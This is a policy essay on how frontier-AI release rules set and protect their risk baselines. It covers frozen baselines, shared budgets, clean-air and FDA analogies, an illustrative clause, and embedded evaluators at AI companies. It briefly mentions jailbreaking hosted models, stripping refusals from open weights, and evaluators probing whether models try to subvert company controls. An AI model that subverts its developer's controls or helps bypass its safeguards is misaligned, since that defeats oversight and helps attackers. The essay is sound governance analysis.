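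Journalists and regulators can see a sudden fall in standards, such as several companies weakening their protections in the same month, and Williams and colleagues expect a quicker public backlash than when risk grows gradually. Gradual growth is harder to notice because no single decision looks wrong. Someone has to add up the changes and compare the total with the original baseline, and no individual developer has much reason to do this for the whole industry.

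The companies recognize both problems. Their Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that each stay below a threshold but compound into a significant increase. It also warns that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else.

The Berkeley researchers reject judging each open-weight release against the last, which they call a "slippery slope". They also object to comparing a new frontier model with every model already available, because some widely copied models lack adequate safeguards and can cause significant harm. If the baseline included those models, it would already have drifted before the developer used any of the margin the rule allows.

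### What each remedy would allow

A rule-writer can freeze the baseline, give all releases a shared budget, let the baseline fall but never rise, exclude models that breach the standards, or give the baseline an expiry date. The table applies each remedy to the relative test alone, assuming a starting baseline of 30, a 5-point margin, and releases seven weeks apart. In the last column, an outsider publishes the weights of a model scoring 60 before anyone else releases anything.

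| Remedy | Highest score within ten full-margin releases | Highest score allowed just after the outsider's release |
|---|---|---|
| None (moving baseline) | 80 | 65 |
| Baseline frozen at 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Shared budget of 8 points | 38 | 35, or no release at all if the outsider's model counts |
| Baseline that can only fall | 35 | 35 |
| Exclusion of models scoring above 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Baseline that expires and resets once a year | 40 | 35, then 65 after the reset |

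A joint fixed limit of 40 would cap every score in the table. The remedies would still affect how quickly developers reached the limit and how much harm their models added in total.

### Freezing the baseline

A frozen baseline is the simplest remedy and the hardest for competitors to influence. It turns the relative test into a second fixed limit, which is 35 in the example. The limit of 40 is then redundant unless the two limits use different measures, such as a test score and expected deaths.

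Freezing the baseline limits how dangerous any one model can be, but it doesn't limit the number of dangerous models. If ten models each add 10 deaths a year, and the developer compares each one separately with a world that contains none of the others, all ten pass.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed historical baseline ignores changes in the threat landscape, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The objection is fair because if cheaper laboratory equipment doubles the number of people who could carry out an attack, a model with the same test score may do twice as much harm, and a comparison with old tools may not reveal the increase. The owner should be able to correct the baseline for such changes, provided it doesn't use the corrections to add competitors' AI models.

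A frozen baseline also has to remain testable. Companies retire hosted models and search engines change, so a developer may be unable to repeat a test against "the tools of 2023" a few years later. Open-weight models help because, as AISI notes, their providers cannot change or withdraw them. The baseline's owner can store the weights with a fixed collection of documents and record how novices performed with them. It should also test a new group of novices periodically, since people who use AI every day may do better even without it.

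### A shared budget

A shared budget limits the total increase since a fixed date as well as the increase from each release. Let B₀ be the baseline on that date and Bₜ everything available on the day of the decision. A new model m must satisfy:

H(Bₜ with m) − H(Bₜ) ≤ d

H(Bₜ with m) − H(B₀) ≤ D

The upper line is the ordinary relative test with a moving baseline. The lower line limits the combined increase from all releases since the starting date, including the new one, to D. If d is 10 deaths a year and D is 25, two developers could each add 10 and another could add 5. After that, no one could release a model that added further deaths until the total fell.

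US clean-air law has combined a ceiling with a budget of this kind since 1977. National standards cap the concentration of each major pollutant in the air. Where the air is cleaner than the standard requires, the Prevention of Significant Deterioration program also limits how far the concentration can rise above a baseline. An area's baseline generally dates from the first permit application for a large new source of pollution there. The permitted rise, or increment, in the annual average of sulfur dioxide is 2 micrograms per cubic meter in large national parks and 20 in most other places.

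Suppose the ceiling is 80 and the increment is 20. An area with a baseline of 30 can rise to 50, but one with a baseline of 70 can rise only to 80. This rule is the joint reading, except that the relative test is cumulative instead of starting again at each release.

New sources of pollution in an area share its increment, the amount by which pollution may rise above the baseline. A company that wants to build a large plant must count what others have added since the baseline date, so it cannot get a permit just by showing that its own contribution is small. It must also install the best available pollution controls, even if most of the increment is unused. A release rule should likewise require the best available safeguards even when most of the allowed increase in risk is unused, or developers may treat the unused part as permission to skip them.

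Plants that close or cut their emissions free up room for others. A developer could similarly free up room by withdrawing a hosted model, since the harm it was adding would largely stop. An open-weight model would use up its part of the budget permanently. This gives developers a reason to prefer hosting without a separate penalty for openness.

The analogy is limited because regulators can measure sulfur dioxide with instruments, and it adds up predictably. Estimates of harm from AI are much less certain, and models can substitute for one another or become more dangerous in combination. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks often lack criteria for judging combined risks. They mean different kinds of risk from one system, such as cyberattacks and discrimination, but adding up the risks of successive releases raises some of the same difficulties. A rule should start with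 a separate budget for each harm, so that nobody has to convert privacy violations and deaths into a common unit.

The whole industry also has to share one budget. If each of six developers had its own budget of 8 points over a moving baseline, together they could raise the best score by 48 points, from 30 to 78. A shared budget needs someone to track the total and refuse releases, which in practice means a regulator. A company acting alone can still limit the sum of its own increases since a fixed date. This would keep it from using each of its releases to justify the next, though the industry could still drift.

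If a shared budget goes to whoever applies first, developers will hurry to release models before it runs out. The regulator could reduce this pressure by making part of the budget available each year, or by auctioning it.

### A baseline that can only fall

Another option is to lower the baseline whenever the alternatives become less dangerous and never raise it. Suppose the best alternative scores 30 only because of a jailbreak in a hosted model. If that model's developer fixes the jailbreak, the baseline might fall to 26 and the highest permitted score from 35 to 31. A frozen baseline would still allow 35, although attackers could no longer get as much help elsewhere.

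This works better for expected harm than for test scores. Open weights cannot become less capable, but defenders can reduce the damage people do with them. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws autonomously. If the organizations fix them and users install the updates, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit.

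The delay before users install an update can itself be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. To lower the baseline, the owner therefore needs evidence that attacks have become harder, not just a count of disclosed or repaired flaws.

Random error can also lower the baseline. If the owner repeats an unchanged baseline test five times, with a standard error of 3 points, and always keeps the lowest result, the baseline will fall from 30 to about 26.5 on average. The owner should lower the baseline only if a second test confirms the drop. A company also has a small incentive to leave flaws in its old model, because fixing them tightens the rule for its next one. A separate duty to fix known jailbreaks would deal with that.

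### Excluding bad comparators, and setting expiry dates

US medical-device regulation shows how comparisons can drift over decades. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell most moderate-risk devices after showing "substantial equivalence" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. The predicate may have reached the market through the same kind of comparison, and the chain can lead back to pre-1976 products that regulators never reviewed for safety.

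Each step in such a chain can look reasonable. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, reached US patients through this process without a clinical trial of its own, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many implants were failing. Its chain included dozens of devices over more than five decades, among them early metal designs that surgeons had already abandoned because they failed so often. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the process, on the grounds that similarity to an earlier device doesn't establish safety, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it.

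The FDA's process does cost much less than a full review, and most of the devices it clears cause no serious trouble. High-risk devices are supposed to need evidence of their own safety, a requirement that resembles replacing the relative test with a fixed limit. But the FDA let makers of metal hip implants keep using the comparison for decades, even though it classed the implants as high-risk. A fixed limit offers little protection if the regulator exempts the products that most need it.

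The law bars manufacturers from using a device as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. They can generally still use a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily, even if the maker did so because the device was failing.

A release rule should exclude models by what they can do rather than copy this narrow exclusion, because a formal finding against an AI developer could take years and a developer in another country may not have broken any rule that applies to it. For example, the rule could exclude any model that scores above the fixed limit once users have removed or bypassed its safeguards. The best remaining alternative would then score at most 40, so even the waiver reading could never allow more than 45. A model released at 45 would not enter the baseline for the next one.

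Exclusion protects well against a single reckless developer but does little to stop small increases from accumulating. Ten developers who each stay under the limit can still raise the baseline to 40, and their harms can add up. Attackers can also still use an excluded model, so developers should continue to report how much their own model adds to everything available to attackers.

An expiry date can apply to the baseline or to a model's approval. If the baseline resets once a year, every model released that year has to stay within 5 points of the same starting level, however many models developers release. If everyone complies, the baseline rises by at most 5 points a year instead of 5 points every seven weeks. A release from a developer outside the rule could still raise it much further at the next reset. The baseline's owner should therefore reset it only after a deliberate decision, publish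 the total rise since the original date, and keep the old baseline if it does not decide in time.

An approval that expires has no effect once a model's weights are public, but it is useful for a hosted model that passed only because a rival's service could be jailbroken. If the rival has fixed the jailbreak when the approval runs out, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or stop offering the model.

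In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of its clearances relied on predicates (the older devices that new ones are compared with) more than ten years old, and that it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. That makes sense for devices, because newer ones often have better safety features. But the newest AI models are usually the most capable, so requiring developers to compare their models with recent ones would make the baseline drift faster.

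### The cost of holding back alone

Developers have a serious objection to a fixed baseline. If a competitor has already released a dangerous capability, a company that refuses to match it may lose customers, staff and influence over standards, while attackers use the competitor's model. The Frontier Model Forum says that without industry-wide or international standards, a static baseline could be unsustainable for developers. Companies are under more pressure to skip costly safety measures when they believe they are in a global race.

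Holding back a release may cost developers less than they fear. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect it if something goes wrong. A developer that cannot publish a model's weights may also still be able to earn money from a hosted version with strong safeguards.

How much a leading developer reduces risk by holding back depends largely on whether competitors would have caught up anyway. Pilz and colleagues argue that falling training costs eventually bring a capability within reach of more developers, whatever the leader does. In that case, holding back only gives defenders time to prepare before someone else releases an equivalent. If followers depend on the leader's releases, for instance because they train on its outputs, restraint slows them down too and is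 worth more.

The objection is strongest against a frozen baseline. Suppose an open-weight model scoring 41 has been available for a year, and a developer wants to release one that scores 38. A baseline frozen at 30 blocks the release even though attackers can already download a more capable model. Blocking it may prevent very little harm from misuse if attackers can easily switch to the other model. The objection mostly fails for accidents and loss of control, because each model's harms add to the total. A baseline that can only fall has the same weakness as a frozen one, and the burden on developers grows each time it drops.

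The effect of a shared budget depends on whose releases count. If models from developers outside the rule count, one reckless company can use up the budget and prevent every careful company from releasing anything, but leaving those models out means total harm can exceed the budget. The clean-air program has a similar problem with pollution from abroad, and the law lets states exclude new foreign sources when they check the increment. A release rule could likewise count only covered developers' models against the budget. The regulator should still publish the total for all models, so that no one mistakes an unused budget for a low level of danger.

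Excluding models above the limit from the baseline puts a careful developer at less of a disadvantage than freezing the baseline, because the baseline still rises with releases that respect the limit. The disadvantage arises mainly when another developer releases a model above the limit, which is also when the careful developer will most want an exception. Granting one would let the developer that exceeded the limit set the standard for the industry. If that developer's model has made the old limit pointless, the limit's owner can revise it openly.

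A yearly reset best answers the objection about outdated baselines, since no developer has to use one for more than about a year. It also gives the weakest protection, because an owner under commercial pressure can adopt a reckless competitor's model as the new baseline at every reset. For harms that attackers could cause as easily with another model, a yearly reset is probably a reasonable compromise if the rule also excludes models above the limit and caps the total rise. For loss of control and mass-casualty weapons, the baseline should stay frozen despite the drawbacks, and the total should have its own cap.

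None of these remedies lets a single company control how much risk the whole industry adds. A developer that thinks its own restraint achieves little therefore has good reason to support a regulator that can hold its competitors to the same baseline.

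## Writing the clause and applying it

A company could adopt something like the illustrative clause below without waiting for a regulator. The numbers in it come from the running example, and a real hazard would need its own.

> 1. This clause covers the help a model gives novices in carrying out cyberattacks. Separate clauses with frozen baselines cover mass-casualty weapons and loss of control.
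> 2. The developer must not release a model if novices using it and a fixed list of tools from 2021 complete more than 40% of the steps in the hazardous-task test.
> 3. The developer must not release a model if adding it to the baseline tools raises the share of steps that novices complete by more than 5 percentage points, or by more than 3 points for open weights.
> 4. The baseline is whichever tools allowed by paragraph 5 help novices most on January 1, 2027. The auditor measures and publishes the baseline score before the developer first tests the model for dangerous capabilities.
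> 5. The baseline includes only tools that the public can use on that date. It excludes models that score above 40% once users have removed or bypassed their safeguards, and models copied from the developer's own. For an open-weight release, it includes only open-weight models and published information.
> 6. Testers remove an open-weight model's refusals before testing it. They test a hosted model with its safeguards on and skilled people helping the novices to bypass them. The model passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is within each limit in paragraphs 2 and 3.
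> 7. The measured increases from all the developer's releases since January 1, 2027 must not add up to more than 8 points. If the developer withdraws a hosted model, that model's increase no longer counts toward the total.
> 8. The developer must not release a model until an independent auditor has confirmed in writing that it passes.
> 9. Before release, the developer publishes every score and interval, the number of trials it started and the auditor's reasons. It may give the names of dangerous alternatives to the auditor alone.
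> 10. The clause's owner reviews the baseline and the numbers every January 1. The old ones apply until the owner publishes new ones, and the total in paragraph 7 never resets.

The list of old tools in paragraph 2 keeps the limit fixed. The clause doesn't need a separate rule for when safeguards are required, because a hosted model that would score above 40 without safeguards can pass only with them.

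Other drafters could reasonably fill most of these blanks differently. The table gives the strongest alternative for each contested choice and the circumstances that would favor it.

| Choice in the clause | Strongest alternative | When the alternative is better |
|---|---|---|
| Covers help to novices | Cover skilled attackers too | The model mainly speeds up people who can already attack |
| Fixed limit on a test score | Fixed limit on expected harm | Defenses change so quickly that the same score soon means a different amount of harm |
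| Baseline that the owner can reset yearly | Baseline frozen for good | The owner is under commercial pressure to loosen the rule |
| Excludes models above the limit | Count everything attackers can use | Nearly all the relevant attackers already use the excluded model |
| Share of steps completed | Share of novices who finish the whole task | Partial progress does no harm |
| Margins of 5 and 3 points | A margin that only covers measurement error | One successful attack could kill many people |
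| 95% confidence for every model | 80% for hosted models | The developer can detect misuse and withdraw the model quickly |
| Budget for one developer | Budget for the whole industry | A regulator can refuse releases |
| Auditor must agree | Public body must agree | The public body has staff who can run or check the tests |
| Scores published before release | Scores to a regulator, summary to the public | The scores would show attackers which tool to choose |
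| Yearly review | Review after each major release or incident | The owner can review quickly without adopting a reckless rival as the baseline |

### Checking a rival's model

Under this clause, a model must stay within the limit however weak a rival's safeguards are. The auditor still has to score rival models for the baseline, which takes much of the same work as justifying a waiver. Williams and colleagues divide that work into three steps: showing that the rival's model has the capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing one's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. The companies' frameworks don't explain how to carry out any of these steps.

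An auditor can establish the capability fairly easily if the rival has published its weights, by downloading the model, removing its refusals and running the same test as on the developer's own model. With a hosted model, outsiders can see only what gets past the safeguards, so they tend to rely on the rival's announcements and model cards, which may report results from tests that aren't comparable.

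A rival that cooperates can provide better evidence. Williams and colleagues note that companies have collaborated on evaluations that could support such comparisons, and cite one from 2025 by OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a useful precedent, but participation is voluntary, and careless companies have the least reason to take part. Using these evaluations to justify waivers would also create a conflict of interest, because each company could relax its own safeguards if it found the other's model capable and poorly protected. An outside body should run the tests if a release depends on them.

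Overestimating a rival's score is the error that favors release at this step. If a rival's model scores 30 but the auditor records 34, the developer gains 4 points of room. The clause limits this error because it excludes from the baseline any model that appears to score above 40.

The safeguards are harder to compare. For open-weight models, the auditor can assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. For a hosted model, testers can try jailbreaks, but a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether the company would have noticed and closed the account the next day. Comparing lists of safeguards proves little, because companies may keep some measures secret for security or competitive reasons, and two companies can get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

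Underestimating the rival's safeguards favors release because it makes the baseline look more dangerous than it is. A developer may also overestimate its own safeguards.

The developer first has to define a "meaningful" increase in total risk, then work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without causing one. A trial can measure what people achieve with both models together, but not how many attackers already know about the rival's model and can run it. Download counts, reports of real attacks and interviews with investigators would give a rough idea, but probably not a reliable number. Assuming that every attacker has already switched to the rival's model favors release.

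Being fairly confident at each step isn't enough. If a developer has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three.

### Who decides

Even with good evidence, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic had not yet published its own view. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

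The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, but it earns money from the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' policies, found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that keeps the decision to itself should at least name the person who makes it and the person who can overrule them.

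An outside auditor has less to gain from the release but depends on the developer for evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a willing company can provide. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For another review, METR (2026) read the complete sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Such access is enough to judge an argument, but to confirm a result under the clause, the auditor would also have to run or supervise the trial.

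An auditor that a developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient, so an industry fund or a regulator should pay the auditor instead. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can find evidence that nobody thought to give them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out these commitments quite differently.

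On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was the first organization to get this kind of access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

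METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, whose biosecurity work bears more directly on misuse, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. A release clause needs to give the most freedom to the evaluator that measures uplift, because the public most needs to see its results.

OpenAI began its program a month later with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls.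 These assessments won't show how much a released model helps an attacker.

Apollo's access is also narrower than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

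Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Readers may therefore be unable to check an unfavorable finding even when Apollo is free to publish it.

A separate METR study shows the value and limits of deep access. From August to October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could not have discovered. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. McCandlish acknowledged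 that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

That defense is reasonable for details of how a company trains its models, but it hardly applies to release test results, because nobody could learn how to build the model from a score of 33 with an interval around it. The clause therefore lists results that the developer must publish.

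By late November 2026, neither embedded program appeared to have published an assessment of a release. According to the companies, the evaluators can investigate and report but cannot stop a release. They could still influence a release indirectly, since a company would find it awkward to launch a model days after a critical report. For now, their evidence affects release decisions only if the company chooses to act on it.

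A public body could have the power to refuse a release. California's SB 53 comes closest to a suitable law, but it does not require approval before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and finds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company could make this much clearer by putting numbers like those in the clause into its framework.

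Companies have begun to ask for more regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that the tests and audits will have any force, and he worries that companies could game the risk assessments. His doubt about audits is fair, because an audit has no effect on a release unless the rule specifies what happens when a model fails.

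A new decision-maker also cannot fix a problem that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is writing mainly about loss of control, where the science is young. For misuse, a clause that states a test, baseline and margin does give an auditor such a claim to check.

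The best arrangement is probably for embedded evaluators to gather the evidence and a public body to decide. Until a public body has the staff and legal power to do this, the developer should give an outside auditor a veto by contract. The developer could later change the contract, but it would have to do so openly.

### Three cases

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, novices score 30 with the old tools (the best admitted tools of any kind) and 22 with the baseline tools (only published information and open-weight models). Each new model below gives novices the same score when added to either set.

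| Proposed release | Score in the form tested | Baseline | Increase | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded hosted model | 33 | 30 | 3 | 5 | Release, if the trial is large enough |
| Open-weight model equal to it | 38 | 22 | 16 | 3 | Hold |
| Model above the limit, as open weights | 43 | 22 | 21 | 3 | Hold |
| The same model, hosted with strong safeguards | 33 | 30 | 3 | 5 | Release, if the trial is large enough |

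The guarded hosted model scores 38 with its safeguards off and 33 with them on. It is comfortably within the limit of 40, and its measured increase of 3 points is within the margin, but the upper end of the interval must also be within the margin. If novices' scores vary as much as in the earlier examples, the upper end would be 6.3 points with 200 people per group, and the model would fail; with 600, it would be 4.9 points, and the model would pass.

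The developer may find it cheaper to improve the safeguards. If this reduced the measured increase to 1 point, a trial with 200 people per group would be enough, with an upper end of 4.3 points.

Some drafters would find the confidence requirement too strict for a model that the developer can withdraw. At 80% confidence, the measured increase of 3 points would pass with 200 people per group, because the upper end of the interval would be 4.7. Using 80% is reasonable if monitoring works well and damage builds up slowly. Other drafters would refuse to count the safeguards, since someone might steal the weights or find a better jailbreak. They would use the score of 38, which gives an increase of 8 points and blocks the release. This seems too strict for a well-secured service, but it would suit a company with weak protection against theft.

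Once released, the model uses 3 of the developer's 8 points. The developer has 5 left for later releases, unless it withdraws this one.

In the next case, another developer wants to publish the weights of a model as capable as the guarded one, so it scores 38. With 600 people per group, the upper end of the interval is 39.3, so the model narrowly stays within the fixed limit. It fails the relative test by a long way, and its 16-point increase is twice the total budget.

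How a drafter treats hosted alternatives can change the increase completely:

- Against permanent alternatives only, as in the clause, it is 16 points.
- Against every tool available on January 1, it is 8 points.
- Against today's tools, including the guarded hosted model, it is 5 points.
- Against the guarded model with its safeguards off, it is zero.

Only the last comparison clearly permits release, and it relies on a version that the public cannot use. A drafter who thinks open weights bring large benefits would do better to argue for a wider margin. With this trial, the margin would have to be about 18 points to permit release. Stating that number would show everyone how much extra help for attackers the drafter accepts in return for the benefits.

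Companies wrote their waivers for the last case. A developer's new model scores 43 without safeguards, and a rival has just published the weights of a model that scores 41 and has no working safeguards. A trial with 600 people per group could easily fail to detect a difference this small.

Under the clause, the developer cannot publish the model's weights, because its score of 43 is above the limit. The rival's release doesn't change this, because the rival's model is also over the limit and so stays out of the baseline. The developer can offer its model as a hosted service if safeguards bring the score down to 33, on the same terms as the guarded model above.

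The developer might ask to relax those safeguards, since attackers can already download a model that is almost as good. The rival's capability and lack of safeguards are easy to establish here, so whether to grant the request depends on total risk. Suppose every would-be attacker can use the hosted service, but only 40% know about the rival's model and can run it. With the safeguards on, that 40% score 41 and the others score 33, for an average of 36.2. With the safeguards off, everyone scores 43, so the average rises by 6.8 points even though the two models differ by only 2.

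The rise would fall to 5 points if 62.5% of attackers could already use the rival's model, and to 2.8 points if 90% could. A drafter who wants a waiver could therefore require evidence that the share is well above 62.5%. Skilled criminals might reach that share within weeks, while novices could take much longer. There is a real argument for a waiver, because strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users.

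The clause still does not allow the waiver, because the developer would be making its own estimate of the share under commercial pressure, and because average scores understate the harm if the last few steps of an attack matter most. If the share is that high, the clause's owner can raise the limit for everyone at the next review and explain why.

### Signs that the clause is failing

A developer can follow every paragraph and still weaken the clause. The clearest warning sign is a baseline named after the evaluation. Once the developer knows that its open-weight model scores 38, it can choose a baseline that makes the increase 16, 8, 5 or zero, and plausibly defend any of these choices. The auditor's dated record of the baseline prevents this only if it predates the first test result. Outsiders should therefore check both dates before they look at the scores. They should also be suspicious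 if a tool is added to the baseline or removed from it between the test and the announcement.

Changing the unit can have the same effect even if the margin stays the same. A model that scores 38 against a baseline of 30 fails a 5-point margin. If the owner switches to counting newly feasible attacks, and the baseline tools already make the whole attack possible for a few people, the same model adds no new attacks and passes. There may be good reasons for the change, such as a better test, but the owner should then report results in both units for at least a year. The review of twelve companies' policies found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no change log.

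Repeated results just inside the margin are harder to interpret. Suppose the upper ends of honest results were spread evenly between 0 and 5 points. The chance of four releases in a row all falling between 4.5 and 5 would then be about 1 in 10,000. But honest developers can also end up there by strengthening a model's safeguards until it passes and then stopping. The auditor can distinguish this from manipulation by checking what changed between trials. If the safeguards improved each time, the clause is working as intended, although the budget will soon run out.

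If nothing changed except the participants, the developer was probably repeating the trial until the model passed by chance. A hosted model whose true increase is exactly 5 points has about a 5% chance of passing one trial, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The developer therefore has to publish the number of trials it started, including those it abandoned, and the auditor should combine all their results.
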